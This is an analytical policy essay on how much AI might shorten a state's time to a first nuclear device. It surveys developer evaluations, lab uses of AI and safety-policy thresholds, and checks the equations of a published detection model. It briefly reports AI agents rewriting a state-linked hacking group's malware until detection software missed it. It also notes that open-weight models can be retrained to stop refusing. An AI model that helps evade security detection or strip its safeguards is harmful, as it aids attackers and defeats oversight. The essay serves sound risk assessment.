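Khlaaf argues that the model lacks the important information, while the other objection is that a determined state can already get enough of it. Both imply that AI would help little, but they can't both be true of the same piece of information. A model trained on public text cannot simply recite useful information that is secret, though it can explain useful public information, which a state could also find in a library.

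Khlaaf is right that models can't recite secrets missing from their training data, but assumes too readily that they can't work them out. Phillips and the young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment had no secret documents either, and they used public sources to produce designs that the government chose to classify. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models had solved two open problems about black holes. A model that can do this may be able to work out some things that were not in its training data, so the absence of secrets from that data no longer shows that its help would be worthless.

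The second doubt is harder to answer for a capable state, whose own physicists can read the same literature. It is weaker for the practical knowledge that earlier programmes gained through failed attempts, because much of that was never published. The NNSA's testers know the right answers and could judge how much of this knowledge a model can reconstruct. Their evidence would settle most of this argument, but it is secret.

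### Why experts called material the bottleneck

The AI industry has largely avoided the problem of classified information. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts. They chose to discuss the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, partly because they could do so without revealing how a weapon works.

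According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026), a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and lack of knowledge is a smaller one. The Forum therefore suggests that it may be better to focus on the physical and computer security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. It expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones, for instance by making it easier to collect and combine scattered public information.

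In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a Vienna Center paper based on the same meetings, Lackner and Kara (2025) give the reasoning behind this. They think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device using public information. The obstacle is therefore a lack of nuclear material. Guards, fences and alarms protect most of the world's supply.

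Some of the experts also doubted how much the latest models add, since older software could already sift large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara conclude that it is uncertain how much additional help these models give an attacker, and that the answer may change as models improve.

The finding is an expert judgement, and the organisers did not test any models. It also concerns people who would have to steal their nuclear material. A state can make its own, as every nuclear-armed state has done, or may already have it. How well the finding applies to a state depends on whether it still has to make the material.

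The conclusion holds up well for a state without fissile material, because most of the time it needs to get a weapon goes into building plants to produce that material. AI might shorten that time a little, whereas a terrorist group would have to steal the material, and its success would depend on getting past the guards.

The finding is of almost no use for assessing a state that already has the material it needs, because the main obstacle the experts identified is gone and they were not asked what the next one would be. Better security at nuclear sites would not slow such a state, because it owns the sites. Neither the Forum's finding nor its warnings about attackers show whether AI can help a state like this.

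### Biological and chemical tests

Developers have tested their models much more thoroughly on biological weapons than on nuclear ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training. It focused its evaluations first on biology, where it thought the possible consequences were worst. Lackner and Kara suggest that developers have also paid less attention to nuclear weapons because progress seems to require nuclear expertise and access to secrets.

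The biological and chemical tests are therefore the best available guide to how an expert would rate a model's help with weapons work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes one of the most detailed sets of these tests. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The testers mostly used an early version trained without the usual refusals.

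Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through weapons scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4.

| Score | What the model's help was worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, like that of a junior specialist |
| 2 | Specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |
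| 3 | Guidance like that of a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare insights of the kind only a few leading experts could give |

The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The reviewers thought the model very strong at summarising literature and at large-scale planning.

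The model's weaknesses matter just as much for a weapons programme. Its first plans were too optimistic, and until someone challenged it, its answers stated that practical obstacles would not be a problem. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to question the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans.

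Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try the weapons task. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans as only marginally feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

In a separate exercise with a peaceful aim, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

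That result bears on the earlier dispute about whether AI can substitute for missing experts. In written planning it nearly did, for people who already had doctorates in a neighbouring field. Many latent states have capable engineers and physicists like these who have never worked on a weapon. The specialists were still slightly better at spotting technical conflicts that the model had missed, and such conflicts can cause much longer delays in a workshop than in a written plan.

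### From a score to a time saving

A score of 2 means that an expert saves "meaningful time", which could be an afternoon or a month. Tests of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, come closer to measuring the time saved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), a review of the system card that Anthropic published in November, quotes results from a similar exercise with two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted reports. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

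The participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the estimate implies that they worked roughly seven and a half times as fast. If a weapons programme would take a year from material to device, and a tenth of that time went on research and planning of this kind, the same speedup in that tenth would save about one month.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the speed-up. Graders guessed how long the work would have taken without the model, and no comparison group did the work that way. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 may be partly because teams with the better model wrote more ambitious reports, which is a gain in quality as well as speed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so some of the time saved in writing might be lost in carrying out the plan. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment",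 such as citing studies that had little to do with the problem.

Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. This supports the graders' view that the model saved a lot of time, though people who have just used a tool are poor judges of how they would have managed without it.

The tests also don't show how much a well-funded organisation would gain. Anthropic wrote in its system card for the earlier Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work, which suggests that amateurs are not the only ones who benefit. But a well-resourced biological programme can be small, so this assessment is a poor guide to how much AI could shorten a nuclear programme that employs hundreds of people or more.

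### No nuclear results in Anthropic's public documents

The Mythos 5.1 system card has no section on nuclear weapons. Its chapter on catastrophic risks covers chemical and biological weapons and the dangers of AI systems acting on their own. It also lists weapons development among the fields where AI could cause harm by greatly accelerating the work of top research teams, which is close to the question of state uplift. But Anthropic tests for this acceleration in its own AI research, not in weapons development. The November announcement of Fable 5.2 mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but none for nuclear weapons.

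Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations misusing its models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons. This is only slight evidence that nobody tried to use AI for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic selected the most notable new cases, it might have reasons to keep a nuclear case quiet, and it cannot see what a state does with a model run on the state's own computers.

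The misuse cases include one finding about states. A hacking group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of its operations. When security software detected one of the group's programs, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the process. At least one organisation that apparently works for a government has therefore rebuilt its daily work around AI, which is unexpected if Montgomery is right about slow adoption. This is unusually easy in hacking because the agent finds out at once whether a program gets through, while a weapons programme rarely gets results so quickly.

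### AI at the American weapons laboratories

The United States is the clearest public example of a state using AI in nuclear weapons work. Its laboratories already have the material, the experts and decades of test data, so their work shows what AI adds when a state has almost everything else it needs. Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories designed with AI help on Venado and another supercomputer, El Capitan. The announcement does not say whether the laboratories used the OpenAI models for it.

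Aires Tide is a cone about 11 feet tall that contains no weapon but records the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several versions from scratch in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, which would normally take about two years.

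On those figures, the work went nearly five times as fast and saved about 19 months. NNSA gives a higher figure, "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Against a two-year baseline, seven times faster would mean finishing in under three and a half months, so NNSA may have meant only the manufacturing or used a different baseline. The speedup falls to between three and four times if the project is counted as ending on 19 May 2026, when Sandia dropped a half-size version from a balloon, about seven months after the work began.

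The team used AI to shape the inside of the vehicle, decide where components should go and improve how it coped with heat and stress. It also changed how the metal body was made, using a 3D printer to produce seven nested pieces at once in less than six days. Sandia says printing the pieces together saved significant time and money. Neither Sandia nor NNSA separates the design tools' effect on the 19 months from the printer's.

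Other recent tests suggest that much of the saving could have happened without AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing* describes a rocket test of a titanium vehicle, 3D-printed by the same organisation that printed Aires Tide. The scientists who flew it praised the ability to test new things cheaply and often. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes Atrax, a test flight that took about 18 months from when it was funded. It was quick partly because the vehicle did not have to match the system the military will eventually use.

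Aires Tide, too, could skip requirements that an ordinary vehicle has to meet, because it was a demonstration that Sandia does not intend to produce. Two years may therefore be the wrong comparison. The project also had political attention, which tends to bring staff and machine time quickly. NNSA presents it as the first result of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to use AI across the national laboratories, although President Trump launched that programme on 24 November 2025, after work on Aires Tide had begun.

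A fair test would need a second vehicle built to the same standard, with the same printer and priority but without AI in the design. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to say AI helped the laboratories finish sooner, but there is no basis for saying by how many months.

In Aires Tide, design and physical work both became faster, which weakens the assumption in estimates of AI speed-ups that physical work stays slow while design gets faster. AI can also propose shapes that a 3D printer can make but an ordinary workshop cannot, so AI and printing may save more time together than separately. The laboratories could do this because they had the printers, the supercomputers and people who could recognise a bad design. Most latent states have fewer of these resources, and a test vehicle is more relevant to delivering a weapon than to building a first device.

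### How fast the models are improving

Most of this evidence goes out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set.

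At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, roughly the time a prepared state might need to turn its material into a first device. A state that began such an effort today would have much better models by the end of it. The NNSA's first tests used a model from 2024, when the best systems still could not complete hour-long tasks, so readers could learn little about present models from those results even if the agency published them.

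Given this trend, the failures of past models do not show that future ones will fail too. Several of the weaknesses that experts saw in Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are faults of judgement, which may shrink as models learn to do longer tasks. But a time horizon describes what a model can complete on a computer, mostly in work where the answer can be checked. It does not measure how much time the model would save, partly because it leaves out the wait for a part to be made or a test to be prepared.

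A second figure from METR is closer to a time saving for a whole organisation. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, and possibly up to three times as fast. Anthropic had judged in September that it saw no sustained doubling caused by AI, so Anthropic and METR are not far apart on the central figure. Anthropic has expert staff, some of the best models in existence and strong reasons to use them, and its work is mostly software, where AI is strongest.

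If a one-year effort to build a first device sped up by the same factor of 1.9, it would finish nearly six months sooner. That estimate is probably too high for most states, because a weapons programme involves much more physical work than a software company does, and a secret programme is harder to reorganise.

Nobody has publicly measured how much sooner AI would give a state a working nuclear device, or shown that it would save six months or even one month. NNSA has kept its tests secret, the Frontier Model Forum studied theft and sabotage, and Anthropic's experts rated plans for other kinds of weapon. The published evidence does suggest that AI would save a growing amount of time in reading, planning and design.

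## How AI developers' safety policies treat help to state programmes

In March 2025 Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, including a nuclear one. It removed that promise when it rewrote its policy eleven months later. It never specified how many months a model would have to save a programme for the help to count as substantial, and neither did OpenAI or Google DeepMind in the frameworks they published in 2025.

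AI developers' safety policies set out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and by 2025 twelve developers had published such a policy. Most of the promises are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

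### Anthropic's threshold for state programmes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a threshold called CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model would reach it if it could substantially improve what "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams could develop. One of Anthropic's examples was "substantially accelerating existing processes". This comes close to defining uplift as time saved, but Anthropic did not specify how much acceleration would be substantial.

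The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), defines the threshold for biology more closely in an appendix. A model would cross the threshold if a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could use the model to come close to matching a world-class state bioweapons team. Anthropic gave no equivalent for nuclear engineers, so the nuclear part of the threshold had no published test.

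A lower threshold, CBRN-3, applied to people with only basic technical training. Anthropic would compare what hypothetical attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. A threshold based on latency would instead measure the time needed to reach a fixed achievement, such as a first working device.

For both thresholds, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

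### Nuclear weapons in the rewritten policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and limited its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Later revisions kept that limit.

| Version | Nuclear weapons | Who the most demanding weapons threshold concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Included with chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Moderately resourced state programmes |
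| 3.0 (February 2026) | No threshold | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | No threshold | Well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist |

Anthropic gives a general reason for the narrower list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), saying it wants to concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and will deal with wider legal requirements in separate documents. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) likewise covers a small number of "particularly salient" risks. The policy doesn't explain why nuclear weapons rank lower. Part of the reason may be that experts see fissile material as the main obstacle, but that view mostly concerns terrorist groups, whereas CBRN-4 was about states.

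The rewrite also weakened what a threshold could require. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped this promise but kept its existing protections. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It also concluded that its thresholds had not created the agreement about AI risks that it had hoped for.

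Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up top research teams covers weapons development in principle, so it could still apply to nuclear weapons work. For now the company tests only whether its models speed up AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. The threshold could also miss help that matters to latent states, since a model could save a weak team many months without dramatically speeding up the best laboratories.

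Anthropic does assess nuclear risk under a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. According to Anthropic, the framework covers nuclear threats and sorts models' abilities into tiers, but its announcement does not describe the nuclear tiers. The system card for Mythos 5.1 quotes the tiers for influence campaigns, which do use numbers. For example, a model in the second tier can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight.

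Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as going beyond the law in places, but on nuclear weapons its compliance framework covers more than the voluntary policy does. The law, SB 53, does not require anyone to measure latency. It defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage that a single incident could cause. If a state built a bomb six months early and never used it, its neighbours would have good reason to be concerned, but there would be no such incident.

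### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a research category, meaning that OpenAI studies the subject but hasn't set a threshold for it. The category's description includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat without detection. This could apply to a state, but the description, like Anthropic's CBRN-4, doesn't specify how much faster the work would have to go.

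The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold that covers nuclear weapons along with chemical, biological and radiological ones. It concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, where that help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. A national nuclear programme would usually have more resources than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds as qualitative accounts of uplift.

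According to the same comparison, Meta uses a stricter test, which depends on whether a model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Help to a capable state would almost never meet this test. If the state could build a bomb in two years without the model, the model has not uniquely enabled the bomb, even if it cuts the time to one year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They must consider whether a model makes such weapons much easier for malicious actors to develop or acquire, or much more harmful. The code does not treat states separately from other actors, and it leaves developers to set their own risk tiers.

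| Document | Nuclear weapons | Actors | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research category, no threshold | Not specified | Significant acceleration, among other things |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold shared with three other kinds of weapon | Low to medium resources | Added expected harm on a severe scale |
| EU code, July 2025 | Developers must assess the risk | Malicious actors in general | Lower barriers or greater impact; developers set the tiers |

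The code calls for one estimate in units of time. A sample framework by METR (2025), drawn mainly from the code, has a section for estimating when a developer's models will become dangerous enough to reach higher tiers. These forecasts don't indicate how much sooner a state would have a weapon.

Developers have acted mainly on the risk from novices. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report which found that several leading developers had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

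### An existing threshold stated in time

Anthropic already has one threshold based on speed, for AI research, and its history suggests how a nuclear version might fare. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

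Version 3.0 did not make clear whether doubling progress meant twice the advance in AI abilities or twice the output per researcher. Anthropic specified the first meaning in April 2026, then revised the threshold again in July and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone measuring a foreign weapons programme would have far less information than Anthropic, which was measuring its own research with full access to its records.

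Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not consider its threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. Anthropic is watching for progress that feeds on itself, and in this case overall progress would stay the same. A nuclear latency threshold would have to count such a case. If sanctions add three months to a weapons programme and AI takes three months off, the programme takes as long as before, but the uplift from AI is still three months.

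### A threshold in months

A threshold based on latency might cover any model that lets a state finish a first nuclear device more than three months sooner than it could with the AI of 2023, assuming the state has fissile material and a competent team new to weapons work. The three-month figure is meaningful only if the threshold specifies what is being timed, the kind of state and the AI used for comparison.

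The comparison needs a fixed date because models improve in small steps. If each of five successive models saves one month more than the one before, none crosses a three-month threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth saves five months compared with having no AI. Anthropic avoided this problem by using 2023 as the baseline for CBRN-3.

The kind of state matters just as much. Suppose a model makes 30 percent of the critical-path work four times faster (these figures are invented).

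| Weaponization time without AI | Months saved | Share of the work AI must speed up to save three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 67 percent |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 33 percent |
| 24 months | 5.4 | 17 percent |

The same model crosses the threshold for the slowest state but not for the other two. A threshold set as a percentage would avoid this, since the saving is 22.5 percent in every row, but a government deciding how fast it must react needs to know how many months are saved. A developer would therefore have to choose one or more reference states in advance, and naming real countries in the policy would cause diplomatic trouble.

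Measuring AI's help in months saved has advantages over describing it with words like "substantial". Outsiders could compare one developer's model with another's, and compare both with sanctions, sabotage or air strikes, whose effects officials already express as months of delay. The measure would also connect a developer's decision to warning time, the time between the detection of a weapons effort and its completion. Saving three months matters much more to a government that expects four months of warning than to one that expects two years. Help with work off the critical path would not count, however impressive, because it would not bring the completion date forward.

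The biggest problem is that nobody can directly test how much AI would shorten a state's path to nuclear weapons, and the best estimates of how long the work takes without AI are secret. Governments could ask cleared specialists to time parts of the work, then use a model of the whole project to estimate the time saved in months. Every step would add uncertainty, particularly for a badly managed programme.

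With so much uncertainty, whether the threshold applies would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. A developer using public figures could not rule out that its model would save a state three months. For example, if weaponization takes two years and AI doubles the speed of half the work on the critical path, the state saves six months. Anthropic's old rule would therefore require the developer to act as though its model had already crossed the threshold. If critics instead had to prove that the model saved three months, they would also fail, and the threshold would never apply.

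A government could partly solve this by keeping the baseline secret and telling the developer only whether its model had exceeded the threshold. The NNSA took a similar approach with its list of warning signs for Anthropic. But outsiders could not check the result, and publishing it would show other states which model was worth having.

Months saved therefore defines the harm well, but a company would struggle to use it as a trigger on its own. Anthropic suggests adding earlier thresholds to its limit on AI research that are easier to measure and have milder consequences. The same approach would suit nuclear risk. Developers could act on simpler tests, such as experts' ratings of a model's help, while a government with access to the secret data estimated how many months those ratings represent.

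### Hosted models and models a state runs itself

Even a perfect threshold would matter only if crossing it triggered measures that slowed the state down. The developer of a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, can refuse requests, monitor conversations and close accounts. Anthropic, for instance, runs its nuclear classifier on Claude traffic. But much of the time a state saved might come from help with ordinary engineering and planning, which a nuclear classifier is not designed to flag.

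Blocking the hosted model also takes away only the time it would save beyond the next best model the state can get. In the 24-month example above, the hosted model saves 5.4 months. If the developer blocks it but the state can download another model that doubles the speed of the same work, the state still saves 3.6 months, so the block delays it by 1.8 months.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, for download. A state can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see the questions, and train it further to stop it refusing. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are published, so its last chance to act is before release. A threshold based on how many months a model could take off a state's path to a weapon would probably be most useful for deciding whether to publish.

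A state might also steal a hosted model's weights. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for CBRN-3 aimed to stop non-state thieves, and version 2.2 of its policy explicitly excluded attacks by employees whom a state had compromised. For AI that could speed up whole fields of research, Anthropic now recommends security that would withstand even well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on the think tank RAND's scale. It presents this as an industry-wide goal and does not promise to reach it alone.

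Distillation is a cheaper way to copy some of a model's abilities, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic (2026) reported one case of illicit distillation involving its most capable class of models, but did not describe it as nuclear-related. A state could also train a model from scratch if it had the computers and researchers.

A foreign developer's policy does not restrain a state that uses a model it has downloaded, stolen or trained itself. Other governments would still need an estimate of how many months the model saves to judge how soon the state could have a weapon.

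## Shorter timelines, detection and warning

The months that AI saves a weapons programme matter most when they let the state finish a weapon before other governments can detect the programme and respond. After detecting it, those governments have to check the evidence, agree on a response with their allies, and carry it out, whether that means inspections, sanctions or an attack.

Suppose a state has its fissile material and needs 12 months to build a device. Other governments discover the effort after six months and need five more to respond, so they finish with a month to spare. If AI cuts three months from the remaining work, they have three months of warning instead of six, and their response comes two months too late. The same cut would hardly matter in a 24-month programme discovered after six months, because they would still have 15 months left.

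The amount of warning also depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. If other governments discover the programme when it reaches a particular stage, and AI speeds up only the work before that stage, the discovery and the bomb both come three months earlier, and those governments still have six months of warning. But a defector may reveal the programme on a date unrelated to its progress, and then any time AI has saved shortens the warning by the same amount.

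### Material is easier to see than weapons work

Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing either give off detectable emissions or need large plants visible to satellites. Weaponization needs far less space and leaves fewer signs. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore long treated the production of fissile material as their main warning sign.

In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved nuclear material that the agency already knows about, but they reveal little about engineering work elsewhere.

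Outside monitoring gives good warning about a state that still has to build plants to make fissile material, because construction takes years. A state that already has the material has passed the stage outsiders were most likely to notice. The remaining work is the hardest for them to see, and it is also where AI advice could probably save the most time.

Iran is close to this position. Inspectors have had no access to some of its key nuclear sites since the strikes of June 2025. In June 2026, the IAEA was relying on satellite images, which showed no activity at those sites (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, Space War). If inspectors returned, they would first check whether their seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

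Former officials expect that restoring "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material has been, will be one of the agency's hardest tasks (RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026)). If inspectors found uranium missing, they might not be able to tell whether it had disappeared a week or a year earlier, so they would not know how much warning time had passed.

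Material production may also become harder to detect. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. Several experts feared that AI and advanced manufacturing together would make weapons-usable material easier to get, and Shaw's team adds that improvements in enrichment technology have already made enrichment less conspicuous. The experts also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise. These are opinions, and the team did not measure how much harder production had become to detect.

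### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the race between hiding a weapons programme and finding it. It compares two scores at each moment *t*. P stands for the technology that helps a state pursue a weapon in secret, including AI, and D stands for the technology that helps others detect it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

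The scores have no units. In 2025, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index starts at −30, which means the detectors are well ahead.

P follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. It cannot pass 120, a cap that represents the limits of material and plants:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Three scenarios differ in their growth rate *g*, which is 0.23 for "Limited AI" (a doubling time of about three years), 0.33 for "Disruptive AI" (25 months) and 1.19 for "Transformative AI" (seven months).

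D rises in steps because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In the standard version, D gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In the version with a large early investment, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it gains 12 points in year one and 10 in each of years three and six.

The index determines the chance that others detect an attempt:

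Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

Here κ sets how sharply the chance of detection falls as hiding gets easier. It is 0.4 in the standard version and 0.6 with the large investment. The chance of detection has a floor of 10 percent. An earlier, simpler formula in the article has a sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as hiding got easier. The formula above behaves as the article describes.

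Allison and Herzog assume ten capable states, each with a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. That gives a rate of 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. As a check, they count the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Excluding those that began before 1991, there were two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year.

One version of the model lets more states try once hiding looks easy. The attempt rate λ then depends on the index too, and can rise to four times its normal level:

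λ(t) = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.10 × (RAI(t) − 40)))]

Multiplying the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding this up over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt

| Scenario | Standard detection | Large detection investment | More attempts when hiding is easier | Investment and more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
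| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The chance of at least one undetected attempt over the decade is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the expected number of such attempts. That chance is 33 percent if R is 0.40 and 76 percent if R is 1.44.

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very fast, they think governments would gain more from controlling the technology itself, or from giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

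### The fast-growth case by hand

The figure of 0.40 for Transformative AI takes only a few steps to reproduce.

1. P catches up with D when 120 / (1 + 5e^(−1.19t)) = 50. This gives e^(−1.19t) = 0.28, so t = 1.07 years.
2. P is then rising so steeply that the chance of detection falls from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within months. For the remaining 8.93 years, about 90 percent of attempts escape.
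3. The expected number is 8.93 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.40.

With the large investment, P reaches D after 1.41 years, by which time D has risen to 62. The expected number is then 8.59 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.39. Three major upgrades to the world's detection systems delay the crossing by only four months.

This result follows from the limits that Allison and Herzog chose. Fully upgraded detection reaches 82, while P can reach 120, so P is bound to exceed detection when AI grows fast. If they had let detection rise to 130, investment would have removed nearly all of the later risk under the same equations. The model assumes that detection can't keep up with transformative AI, so it can't be used to test that claim.

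Investment helps more when states respond to opportunity, cutting the expected number from 1.44 to 0.90. It keeps the final gap at 38 points, just below 40, the level around which attempts increase most steeply. It works mostly by discouraging attempts, since it catches few of them.

### Testing the model

The risk for Limited AI with large investment is near zero only because the count stops after ten years. Allison and Herzog write that P never overtakes D in this case, but by their formula it does after about 10.3 years, because P keeps rising toward 120 while D stays at 82. Without further upgrades, the expected number would reach about 0.2 by year 15.

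Another of the paper's claims conflicts more seriously with its equations. The paper says that raising the detection floor from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the risk in the fast-growth cases. But when the hiders are far ahead, this change only lowers the share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 percent, which reduces the risk by about 6 percent. The appendix reports that lowering the floor from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the risk by about a quarter, which roughly matches the formula but is inconsistent with halving. The error matters because the paper recommends raising the floor as one of the two most effective policies.

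The figures for opportunistic attempts are also slightly off. With the published settings, the formula gives about 1.34 for Transformative AI and 0.42 for Disruptive AI, instead of the published 1.44 and 0.36. Doubling the slope from 0.10 to 0.20 gives results close to the published figures, so they may come from a different setting than the one printed. The order of the scenarios is the same either way.

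Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, and say that the settings for opportunistic attempts rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". Some of the other settings are hard to defend even as plausible assumptions. They chose κ to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions, but the formula gives 90 percent only when the detectors lead by about 5 points. At the 30-point lead the model assumes for today, it gives more than 99.99 percent. No inspectorate would claim a detection rate that high, and the IAEA's experience in Iraq and Syria is evidence against it.

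The growth rates come from general trends in computing and AI, and nobody has measured how much AI helps a state hide a weapons programme. Using METR's recent estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months would raise the Transformative AI figure only to about 0.43. The total cannot exceed 0.45 unless more states try, because the calculation assumes half an attempt per decade and a 10 percent floor.

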